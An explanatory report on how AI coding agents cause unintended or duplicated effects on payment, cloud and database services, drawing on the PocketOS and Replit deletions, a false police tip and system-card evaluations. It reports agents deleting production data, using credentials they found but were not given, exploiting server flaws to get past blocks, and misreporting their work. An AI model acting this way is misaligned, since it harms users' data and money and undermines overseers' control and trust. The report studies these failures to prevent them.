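# Preventing unintended and repeated side effects when AI coding agents use external services

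## How coding agents act on external services

A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs it and calls tools in a loop to complete a task. Much of the software these agents work on depends on external services such as payment processors, cloud platforms, databases and mail senders. A program reaches such a service over a network through its API (application programming interface), the set of requests the service accepts from other programs. Some requests only fetch information, but others move money, delete records or email customers. An agent can send one of these when nobody wanted it, or repeat one that should have been sent only once.

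Agents already account for a large share of some traffic to external services. Banna reports in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agents make 70% of the requests for API resources that come through the payment company Stripe's command-line tool. They also make nearly 40% of the visits to Stripe's documentation, which suggests that many of them are writing payment code as well as calling the service directly.

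### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs to handle a user's request. The harness, the software around the model, combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

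The model acts on external services only through tools. Willison's *How coding agents work* explains that a tool is a function that the harness makes available to the model. The model writes the function's name and arguments as text, and the harness extracts that text and executes the function. Most agents have a dozen or more tools, and the most powerful tools run terminal commands or whole programs.

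The model keeps no memory between queries, so the harness replays the conversation each time. The model's only information about the state of a payment service is therefore the text in its prompt, such as a "charge succeeded" response. If the connection dropped, the prompt contains an error message and no information about whether the money moved. Once a conversation passes a size limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may omit details of an early request.

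The harness runs the calls and applies the permissions, so the choice of model only partly determines what an agent will do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and concluded that many apparent model failures begin in the system around the model.

### Requests, credentials and environments

Suppose a shop sells coffee by subscription, and its owner asks an agent to add monthly billing to the shop's software. The job involves three external services. A payment service charges the customer's card, a database records who has paid, and a mail service sends the receipt.

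Each request to these services is either a read, which gets information without changing anything, or a write, which changes something. In Stripe's API, for example, looking up a customer is a read and charging the customer is a write. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* classifies GET requests as reads and POST and DELETE requests as writes.

In programming, a side effect is any change, wanted or unwanted, that a request or program makes outside itself. The charge, the new database row and the receipt are all side effects, and they are why the owner wants the software.

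A program needs a credential to send any of these requests. A credential is a secret that identifies the account the program may act on. Stripe uses an API key, a string of characters sent with each request. Stripe warns that any person, agent or system with an account's secret key can create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts. Stripe can check whether the key is valid and what it permits, but the key contains no information about what the shop's owner asked the agent to do.

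Most work on billing software should happen in a test environment, a copy of the service where actions have no real consequences, rather than in the production environment, which real customers use. According to Stripe's *API keys*, a sandbox and "live mode" have separate keys, objects in one are not accessible from the other, and card networks process payments only in live mode. In the sandbox, a developer can pay with the card number 4242 4242 4242 4242 to simulate a successful Visa charge, according to Stripe's *Test your integration*.

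Going live then involves replacing a key that starts with "sk_test_" with one that starts with "sk_live_". The billing code can stay the same, because the key determines whether a charge is simulated or real. Developers usually store the key outside the code, and an agent that uses the wrong one may see only that its request succeeded.

### Two routes to an effect

An agent can change an external service by calling it during a task. It may run a command in a terminal, write and run a short script, or use a tool that someone has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The AI company Anthropic launched MCP in 2024 and describes it as an open standard for connecting agents to external systems. For the coffee shop, the agent might create a subscription plan in the payment service, add a table to the database and send a trial receipt. Each of these calls passes through the harness,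 but the protection it provides can be uneven. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which restricts what commands can reach, covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

The agent can also act on external services through the integration code it leaves behind. Once the owner accepts the code, the shop's server runs it, and a billing job charges every subscriber on the first of each month. The agent's session is over by then, so no model reads the replies and no harness requests permission. The server also holds the live payment key, even if the agent only ever had a test key. Keeping the agent away from production therefore prevents it from charging real customers during the session, but doesn't prevent the billing job from charging them a month later.

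| Service | While the agent works | When the shop runs the code |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Agent creates a plan and makes a trial charge | Job charges each subscriber every month |
| Database | Agent adds a table for payments | Job records each payment |
| Mail service | Agent sends a trial receipt | Job sends each customer a receipt |
| Who can stop a bad request | The model, the harness, or a person watching | Only checks in the code or in the service |

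The routes overlap when the agent runs the billing job to see whether it works. This is ordinary good practice with a test key, but if the key is live, the agent's check is also the first real billing run.

### Why code makes approval harder

An agent that calls tools one at a time returns to the model after each call, and a cautious user can ask to approve every step. A script that makes the calls removes most of those stops. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of an agent that must find out which members of a 20-person team overspent their travel budget. If the agent fetches each person's expenses with a separate tool call, more than 2,000 expense items pass through the model's prompt. Anthropic recommends instead that the model write one script that fetches everything, does the sums and prints only the names of the two or three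 people over the limit. A script that makes 20 or more calls eliminates at least 19 passes through the model.

That example only reads data. Suppose instead that the coffee shop has 4,000 subscribers and the agent writes a script to bill them all for the first month. The request for approval might show only "python bill_subscribers.py". The script's loop charges each subscriber, adds a database entry and sends a receipt, which makes 12,000 writes in total.

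Retries can raise the number further. Many programs reach a service through a client library, ready-made code that handles the connection and often resends failed requests automatically. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) imitated common library defaults by allowing up to three retries per request. With that setting, the script could make 16,000 attempts to charge a card. The word "retry" might not appear in the script or in the command that starts it.

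Permission systems tend to attach approval to the command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read files without approval but needs approval to run shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the user chooses not to be asked again, that choice holds permanently for the same command in the same project folder. File edits need separate approval, which the user can extend to the end of the session. A careful user therefore has a chance to read a script before it runs. But someone who approves both kinds of request without checking them may run a script that has changed under the same name since they last read it.

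Experienced users often let coding agents act without manual approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users still monitor the agent, and they interrupt it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. However, interrupting the agent helps little if it has already finished a fast loop.

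In the same study's sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's customers, nearly half of them in software engineering, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A model classified each call in isolation, and the figure doesn't measure how many effects each call had. A shell command that starts a script counts as one call even if the script sends 4,000 emails.

Scripts still have advantages. A loop written in code does the same thing each time, and a person can read and test it first. Anthropic found that agents made fewer errors when they wrote such logic in code than when they handled results in natural language; on one benchmark the score rose from 46.5% to 51.2%. In Anthropic's design, the script pauses whenever it needs a tool, and the request goes to the developer's own system with a label showing that it came from code, so that system can still refuse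 it. An ordinary script with a network connection and a payment key sends its requests straight to the service, and the harness receives only what the script prints. Anthropic lists operations that are safe to retry (idempotent) among those best suited to calls from code, but charging a card is not automatically safe to retry.

### Unintended actions and duplicate effects

An unintended action is one that the user did not ask for and would object to, even if it served the task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies and formally defines a closely related kind of action, which it calls "overeager". An action is overeager if the user's request authorizes it neither explicitly nor implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place listed in advance as sensitive, such as the folder that holds login keys.

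In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, and another is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the production database address and API key. Three of the four agents in the illustration deleted that backup. They completed the tidying, but the business would have lost access to its own services.

The word "implicitly" is hard to apply. By asking for billing, the coffee shop's owner plainly authorized the agent to create a database table, even without mentioning one, but not to drop an existing customer table because of a name conflict. Moving the shop to a more expensive mail plan because the current one can't send enough receipts is harder to classify. It serves the task but spends the owner's money, so a sensible contractor would ask first.

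A duplicate effect occurs when an action the user wanted happens more times than the task required. The usual cause is a lost reply. For example, an agent asks a payment service to charge a card, and the service does so, but the connection fails before the reply arrives. To the agent, this looks the same as a request that never reached the service, and if it tries again, the customer is charged twice. Integration code can make the same mistake without an agent, and a network or queue can deliver a single request twice even when nobody retries it.

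Li counts an effect as duplicated even if someone later undoes it, because a customer who was charged twice and then refunded was still charged twice. A test that checks only final balances would pass an agent that made this mistake and refunded one charge. Li instead recorded every effect as agents carried out tasks on six simulated services, including billing, mail and a database. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an effect, so an agent's own report is poor evidence that it charged a customer only once.

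Unlike a bug that only gives a wrong answer, both failures change something outside the program. If the agent writes a sales report that adds up the month's revenue incorrectly, a programmer corrects the code and runs it again. The same arithmetic error in the billing job could charge each customer a hundred times the price of the coffee, which would be an unintended action because the error reached the customer's card. Ordinary coding tests do little to catch such failures. Qu and colleagues point out that these tests check whether the agent solved the stated task, and that an agent can solve it in full while destroying credentials.

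This report is about harmless requests, from people entitled to make them, that an agent or its code could have carried out without damage. It does not cover attacks, in which an outsider might steal the shop's payment key or plant instructions in a web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). Some of the same precautions help against attacks. For example, a key that cannot issue refunds stops a thief from issuing them, as well as an agent acting by mistake. But attackers look for gaps in a defense and change tactics when they find one closed, so defending against them requires separate methods and tests.

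## How agents come to take actions nobody asked for

Unintended actions tend to begin with ordinary work. In the best-documented cases, the agent had a legitimate task and a working credential, and the service did exactly what the request specified. Readers can learn from published cases the order in which things went wrong and what somebody could have noticed earlier, but not how often agents cause damage, because people rarely write about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

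### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. Most public details of the session come from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who posted a long account on X the next day.

According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the company's software, when it ran into a credential mismatch (a login that did not fit the system it was meant for). The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, the company's cloud host, instead of reporting the mismatch.

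Deleting a volume through Railway's API requires a token. The agent looked for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says nothing in Railway's token-creation process warned him that the token could also delete production data.

The agent then sent a single request containing the token, the name of the operation (volumeDelete) and the volume's identifier. Railway's API deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place, so Crane lost access to both.

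The newest copy of the database Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild those records from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe, which the agent had not called, was also still billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

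More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered all of the data, according to its own account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface. Crane had thought they were destroyed, as Railway's documentation said they would be.

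Other Railway customers could not count on the same recovery. In the forum thread *Recover deleted rows from SQLite on Railway Volume*, Railway told a customer with missing records that it does not offer data recovery for "user-initiated actions". Another customer, docrocket-mad, accidentally deleted part of a production database. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad cited Railway's April 29 post about PocketOS and asked for the same check of the disaster backups.

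Railway's account confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that nobody had told it to delete a database. Crane is the only source for the nature of the staging task, the token's original purpose, the nine-second figure, the safety rules in the agent's instructions and the harm to the rental businesses.

The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than either account. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked, which many readers took as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models generate such statements from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. Because a model keeps no memory between queries, its explanation is new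 text about the transcript and may not match what led to the deletion.

The agent confessed to breaking a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted concerns git, the program that tracks versions of code, whereas the agent had deleted a volume at a cloud host. A person would see that the rule's purpose also covers that deletion, but a deployer should not rely on a rule about git to prohibit deletions at a cloud host.

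### The dispute over fault

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He notes that Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy a production environment, but none stopped this one. He also cites a December 2025 incident, after which a Cursor team member acknowledged a "critical bug" in enforcing a mode that is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything. He criticizes Railway at greater length for letting one request delete production data without confirmation, keeping backups with the data they were meant to protect, and issuing tokens that could do anything. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) concluded that he held Railway more responsible than the agent.

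He left the model's responsibility for a later post. He did anticipate the objection that he should have used a better model, and pointed out that PocketOS was already paying for Anthropic's flagship.

Defending Railway, Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the agent's request like any other authenticated request and carried it out immediately, as deployment scripts rely on it to do. He also contradicts Crane on tokens, saying that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project. But he concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make this option obvious, and that the easiest path gave the token in this incident more access than the work required.

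Railway also gave people using its dashboard 48 hours to recover a deleted volume, while deletions made by programs through its API took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway added the same 48-hour delay to the API. Tom's Hardware read the company's post as an apparent admission of some culpability, and heise online's *AI agent deletes data* argued that missing safeguards at Railway made the disaster possible.

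Others blamed the customer. In sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one participant argued that anyone who doesn't leave a production key "in a random file" should be fine. Commenters at Tom's Hardware said Crane was responsible for his own backups and should have kept the agent away from production.

An earlier incident helps separate Railway's responsibility for the PocketOS deletion from the agent's. On April 13, eleven days before that deletion, a Railway customer found two volumes attached to a database at the same location, which stopped it from starting. The customer tried to delete the spare volume with the same API operation the agent later used, but deleted the production data instead, according to the forum post *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026). The operation was therefore already dangerous for someone who was entitled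 to delete a volume but picked the wrong one. In the PocketOS case, nobody had asked for a deletion, and the design of Railway's API does not explain why the agent attempted one.

The accusations are therefore mostly compatible. The model produced the request and Cursor ran it. PocketOS had stored the token there, and Railway had built its API to delete immediately. A change at any of these steps would have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse. A company in PocketOS's position directly controls where it keeps its tokens and backups, but has much less influence over how a model responds to an error.

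### The Replit deletion

A similar case had drawn wide attention nine months earlier, in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a platform that writes and hosts software. According to his posts on X, he had declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing more without his permission. The agent ran a database command anyway and wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

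When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after its queries returned no data. This explanation deserves the same caution as the one Crane received. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database, but he tried one and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing their code.

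Models have changed a great deal since then, so the case is poor evidence of how a current agent would respond to a freeze. Its main lesson is about the setup, in which nothing outside the model enforced the freeze. Lemkin's instruction existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent's connection to the live database still accepted writes. The safety rules in Crane's project had the same weakness.

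### Anthropic's report on real websites

Crane and Lemkin published their cases because they had suffered the damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides a developer's own record, drawn from tests and from work inside the company. Published on October 9, it covers browsing and research tasks as well as technical work, and it groups the actions into four categories:

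- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw in its software
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. The company notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

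Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several of the cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found a flaw in software on the university's server and ran commands there. In another, during an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee. Both models were doing legitimate work when they crossed a limit set by the system's owner.

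The false police tip had a different cause. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general.

On July 18, 2026, at 11:27 p.m., the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. The website contained no description of a perpetrator. The model submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

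Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days later. The police learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them, on October 7 by most accounts and October 8 by Anthropic's. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never gone forward for investigation, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department called the delay "unacceptable". The spam marking probably limited the harm more than anything Anthropic did, because nobody at the company knew about the submission for ten weeks.

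Anthropic attributes most of the behavior in its report to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. That explains the university server and the unpaid fee, but not the police tip, where nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic says Claude appears to have been producing example content in that case and was not trying to mislead anyone, though the company says its view may change with further analysis.

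Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It stopped some evaluations that used public websites and moved others offline, and it is moving its internal agents onto centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment. It is also changing how it trains its models, but says alignment training alone is not yet enough. In Anthropic's tests, new tooling blocked every case in the report. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since the company already knew what those cases looked like. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure and said it highlighted the need for independent verification.

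### Guessing which environment or object is meant

Services identify objects by codes that mean little to a reader. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume contained an identifier beginning "3d2c42fb", but nothing to show whether the volume belonged to staging, production or both. An agent working on staging could easily treat any volume it came across as a staging volume.

Abdelwahab argues that people know "production" and "staging" mean different things even when an API treats them alike, and that agents often don't. People make this mistake too, as did the customer who deleted the wrong volume on April 13. But someone choosing between two volumes has a reason to compare them, while an agent that has already assumed which environment it is in may have no reason to check.

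Before a destructive request, the session's log should show that the agent looked up what the identifier refers to and what else depends on it. A missing lookup is a warning sign. By its own account, the agent at PocketOS made no such check. A person asked to approve a command can likewise check whether the command and the output above it show which object will change. If the coffee shop's agent proposes to delete a database and nothing on the screen distinguishes the trial copy from the one with 4,000 subscribers, the owner has good reason to refuse.

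### Treating an obstacle as something to get round

At PocketOS the obstacle was a login that did not work, and at the university it was a tool that the model could not reach. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the Railway user johanstivenrengifo reports a smaller example. The user asked Railway's integrated AI agent to analyze a connection error, and the agent deleted the database and its disk and set up a new, empty database. That database may well accept connections, so an agent that treats the error as the whole problem can count this as a repair.

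Abdelwahab writes that Railway's own agent uses a specific set of tools and leaves every destructive operation for the user to review. If the report is accurate, either those protections were not yet in place or the user still did not understand what was about to happen. Abdelwahab also claims that an agent using Railway's MCP server cannot "go rogue" because the server offers only predefined tools. The report casts doubt on this claim, since a predefined deletion tool can still delete the wrong thing.

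Developers can't simply train persistence away, because much of an agent's usefulness depends on it. When a program fails because a software package is missing, most users want the agent to install the package and carry on. That fault is in the agent's own workspace, whereas a fee or a rejected login may be a limit that somebody set on purpose. The two are hard to tell apart because the error messages often look much the same.

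The warning sign is a change in the kind of action the agent takes after an error. It switches from reading and diagnosing to deleting or replacing, or it starts searching for a different credential. At PocketOS, the agent searched for a token after the mismatch and before the deletion, so the search was the last visible warning. That warning would have helped only if someone had been watching or the harness had paused the session at that point. The mismatch probably existed before the session began, and if so, a developer who tried the staging login first would have found it.

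### Using authority that was available but not granted

A credential determines what a service will accept, which can be far more than the user meant to allow. Crane had created his token to manage domains and had not given it to the agent, but it could also delete volumes. Claude Mythos 5 likewise obtained a token from the state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the database. In the Replit case, Lemkin had let the agent change the database, then told it that it no longer had permission but left its access in place.

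The service could not detect the problem in any of these cases, because a valid token looks the same whether its owner gave it to the agent or the agent found it in an old file.

This risk is the easiest of the four to spot in advance, because the credentials are in place before the agent starts. Crane could have found the token by searching the project's files, and a narrower token would have limited what the agent could do with it. There was also a public warning about the model ten weeks before the deletion. In February 2026, Upstox's *Claude AI model showed signs of covert sabotage, aided chemical weapons research* (2026) described a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had taken unauthorized actions in tests, such as sending emails. Crane could not have known from this which session would go wrong, but it was a reason to assume that the agent might use any credential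 it could read.

### Taking a real system for a test

Claude Haiku 4.5 was producing examples, but the police form was real. The same confusion contributed to more serious incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

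The instructions for the web-page task prohibited purchases and new accounts. This would be unnecessary on a website that can't process them, so the author must have known that the model would be visiting live pages. But a list of prohibited actions covers only what its author thinks of, and this one omitted tip lines because the author hadn't thought of them. An instruction to submit nothing would have covered them, and using an offline copy of the pages would also have worked.

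Before a test begins, a developer can look for live connections, such as a real web address, an open route to the internet or a production credential. Stripe's key prefixes make a production credential easy to spot, but many services have no marker as clear. A police tip form, for example, looks the same whether the user is a witness or a model inventing examples.

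## What model training prevents and how developers measure it

A model's developer can train it not to respond to a failed login by deleting a disk. A deployer can only choose among the resulting models. The main public evidence for making that choice is the system card, a safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. System cards need careful reading because developers change their tests from one card to the next, and many of the tests involve files on a computer rather than external services such as the coffee shop's payment processor.

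### Training a model to keep a user's edits

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training aimed at one failure. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. Suppose the coffee shop's owner corrects a price in a file while the agent is reorganizing it. The agent finds a change it did not make and could remove it by running `git reset --hard`, which would also discard every other uncommitted edit to the project's tracked files. OpenAI notes that innocent requests such as "clean the folder" can lead to such commands.

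OpenAI addressed the problem during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. A second model played the user and made conflicting edits while the coding model worked. The coding model earned a reward if it finished the run without reverting those edits. OpenAI also added instructions to its Codex command-line tool for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

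The reward teaches the model one narrow behavior, which is to leave other people's edits in place. This might also make the model more careful with other people's databases, but only a separate test could show that.

### The destructive-actions evaluation

To check the training, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how well a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores for four models, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds the three GPT-5.6 models (the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna). A perfect score is 1. The stricter score in the last column measures whether a model completes a difficult task without overwriting anything.

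| Model | Avoidance, April 2026 card | Avoidance, July 2026 card | Avoidance and correct result, July 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The score rose from 0.76 to 0.88 with the new training, halving the gap to a perfect score, but training may not account for the whole increase. OpenAI says it evaluated and deployed its earlier models with extra prompts urging caution, and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. Someone who runs an older model in another company's harness may not get those prompts, and so may not see the published score.

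GPT-5.3-Codex did much worse on a related test, in which the agent had to undo its own changes at the end of a long session while keeping the user's. According to OpenAI, it scored 0.08 for preserving the user's work, compared with 0.18 for the model it replaced. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had trained on this kind of cleanup, scored 0.57. Learning not to revert edits during a task had evidently not taught GPT-5.3-Codex to tell its own work from the user's afterwards. If the skill carried over so poorly between two tasks involving the same files, there is little reason to assume it carries over to work on a cloud host.

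### Why GPT-5.6 overstepped more often

GPT-5.6 Sol was only slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, but OpenAI found a clearer decline across a wider range of behavior. Sol took more "severity 3" actions than GPT-5.5, meaning misaligned actions that would probably surprise a reasonable user and meet with strong objections. OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling monitoring systems and uploading credentials to unapproved services. Severity 4, the highest level, is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has not observed any severity 4 actions in Sol.

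OpenAI estimated the change before release with what it calls a deployment simulation:

1. It took records of coding sessions inside OpenAI and cut each one off before the agent's final turn.
2. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn from the same starting point.
3. Because real tool calls could have changed real systems, another model made up the tools' replies, using a copy of the code as it had stood at the time.
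4. A monitoring model read the result, including the agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought), and assigned a severity from 0 to 4.

To test how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI asked a model to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated sessions. The model mistakenly picked the simulated session 42% of the time; a rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored employees' actual use of Sol, which is good evidence that the simulation did not cause the effect.

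Two cases from that internal use resemble the PocketOS deletion. In one, a user authorized Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

In the other case, the user had asked Sol to keep a remote job running, but the job could not read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied a file of access tokens and two other files to the remote machine, and restarted the job. Nobody had authorized it to find or move those credentials.

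OpenAI attributes such behavior to overeagerness and to an overly permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treats anything the user has not clearly prohibited as allowed. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings explains part of the increase. System prompts that stress persistence can strengthen the effect. OpenAI says the absolute rates remained low but advises users to supervise the model's coding work, especially in long sessions.

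### The deletions after release

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on July 9, 2026. That month, two developers complained publicly that the model had irreversibly deleted their files. The Decoder reported that OpenAI confirmed this had happened "in a handful" of cases, when users had turned on Full Access Mode and the model was running without a sandbox.

OpenAI said the model tried to change HOME, the setting programs use to find a user's personal folder, to set up a temporary folder, and then mistakenly deleted the real personal folder. OpenAI called this "an honest mistake" and said it was extremely rare but should not happen even in an unprotected mode. It responded by updating its developer documentation, steering users toward safer permission modes and adding safeguards, and it promised a post-mortem.

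OpenAI's explanation of the deletions points to a different kind of failure from the behavior in the system card, although The Decoder connected the two. Sol deliberately deleted virtual machines 5, 6 and 7 after stretching the user's permission to cover them. In the HOME cases, a deletion meant to be harmless apparently hit the wrong target. Training a model to respect limits may not prevent such mistakes, because they are not deliberate violations. A sandbox that blocks changes outside the project folder would protect the rest of the personal folder from both kinds of failure.

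OpenAI has also worked on overreach in models that run for long periods. It reports that it turned observed failures into adversarial tests, and that improving on those tests led to safer behavior in production. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. This is relevant to instructions like Lemkin's code freeze, which must hold for the whole session. OpenAI also added a monitor that watches the entire session and can pause it.

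### Anthropic's tests of destructive behavior

Anthropic measures destructive behavior in coding in several ways, including a "destructive production" evaluation. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed this evaluation 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2% of the time, and Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time. Opus 4.6 is the model that deleted PocketOS's database. These percentages are failure rates on a test and don't measure how often the models cause damage in customer sessions.

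In a second test, which resembles OpenAI's simulation, Anthropic had models continue transcripts from Claude Code. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 in both versions of the test. In a separate behavioral audit, Anthropic found several undisclosed destructive actions by Opus 4.6 and by earlier versions of Mythos Preview, but none by the final version. Undisclosed damage is particularly serious at an external service because the user has no reason to check for it.

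The final version still took reckless shortcuts when the stakes were lower. Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the earlier versions' worst behavior came from trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, not from hidden goals. This is consistent with OpenAI's diagnosis of overeagerness.

Newer Claude models have not improved consistently. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, but ranks the later Mythos 5 about level with Opus 4.8 in overall alignment and slightly behind Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 still sometimes acts destructively in service of a user's goals, and Anthropic's analyses of the model's internal workings indicate that it is aware at the time that the actions are transgressive. If so, the model already knows the rule in those cases, and repeating it in the prompt may not help much.

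### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) reports tests that more closely resemble work with external services. OpenAI put its models in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, sales and project management. It designed the tasks to make mistakes easy, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, but each task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the model when it must stop and get the user's approval. Users get this policy by default.

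| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra, the newer model, did much better than Sol, but Sol also improved a lot when given the written policy. On unauthorized transactions, Sol with the policy did almost as well as Astra without it. A deployer who leaves such a policy out of a custom agent could miss much of the improvement that a better model would bring.

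Scores also depend on how difficult the test is. In the GPT-5.6 card, Sol scored 0.98 for handling confirmations of financial transactions, but in the harder workplace test it made unauthorized transactions 7.4% of the time, even with the policy.

Another test measures how often models try to get around barriers. Each scenario began just after the model had hit one, such as an "access denied" error. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. Most scenarios were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the outside controls that might have stopped some of the attempts. Even so, an agent that tries to get past a barrier in about one in five runs should not have access to credentials it doesn't need.

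OpenAI repeated its deployment simulation on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs at severity 3 or above (0.063%), compared with 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one severe case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service.

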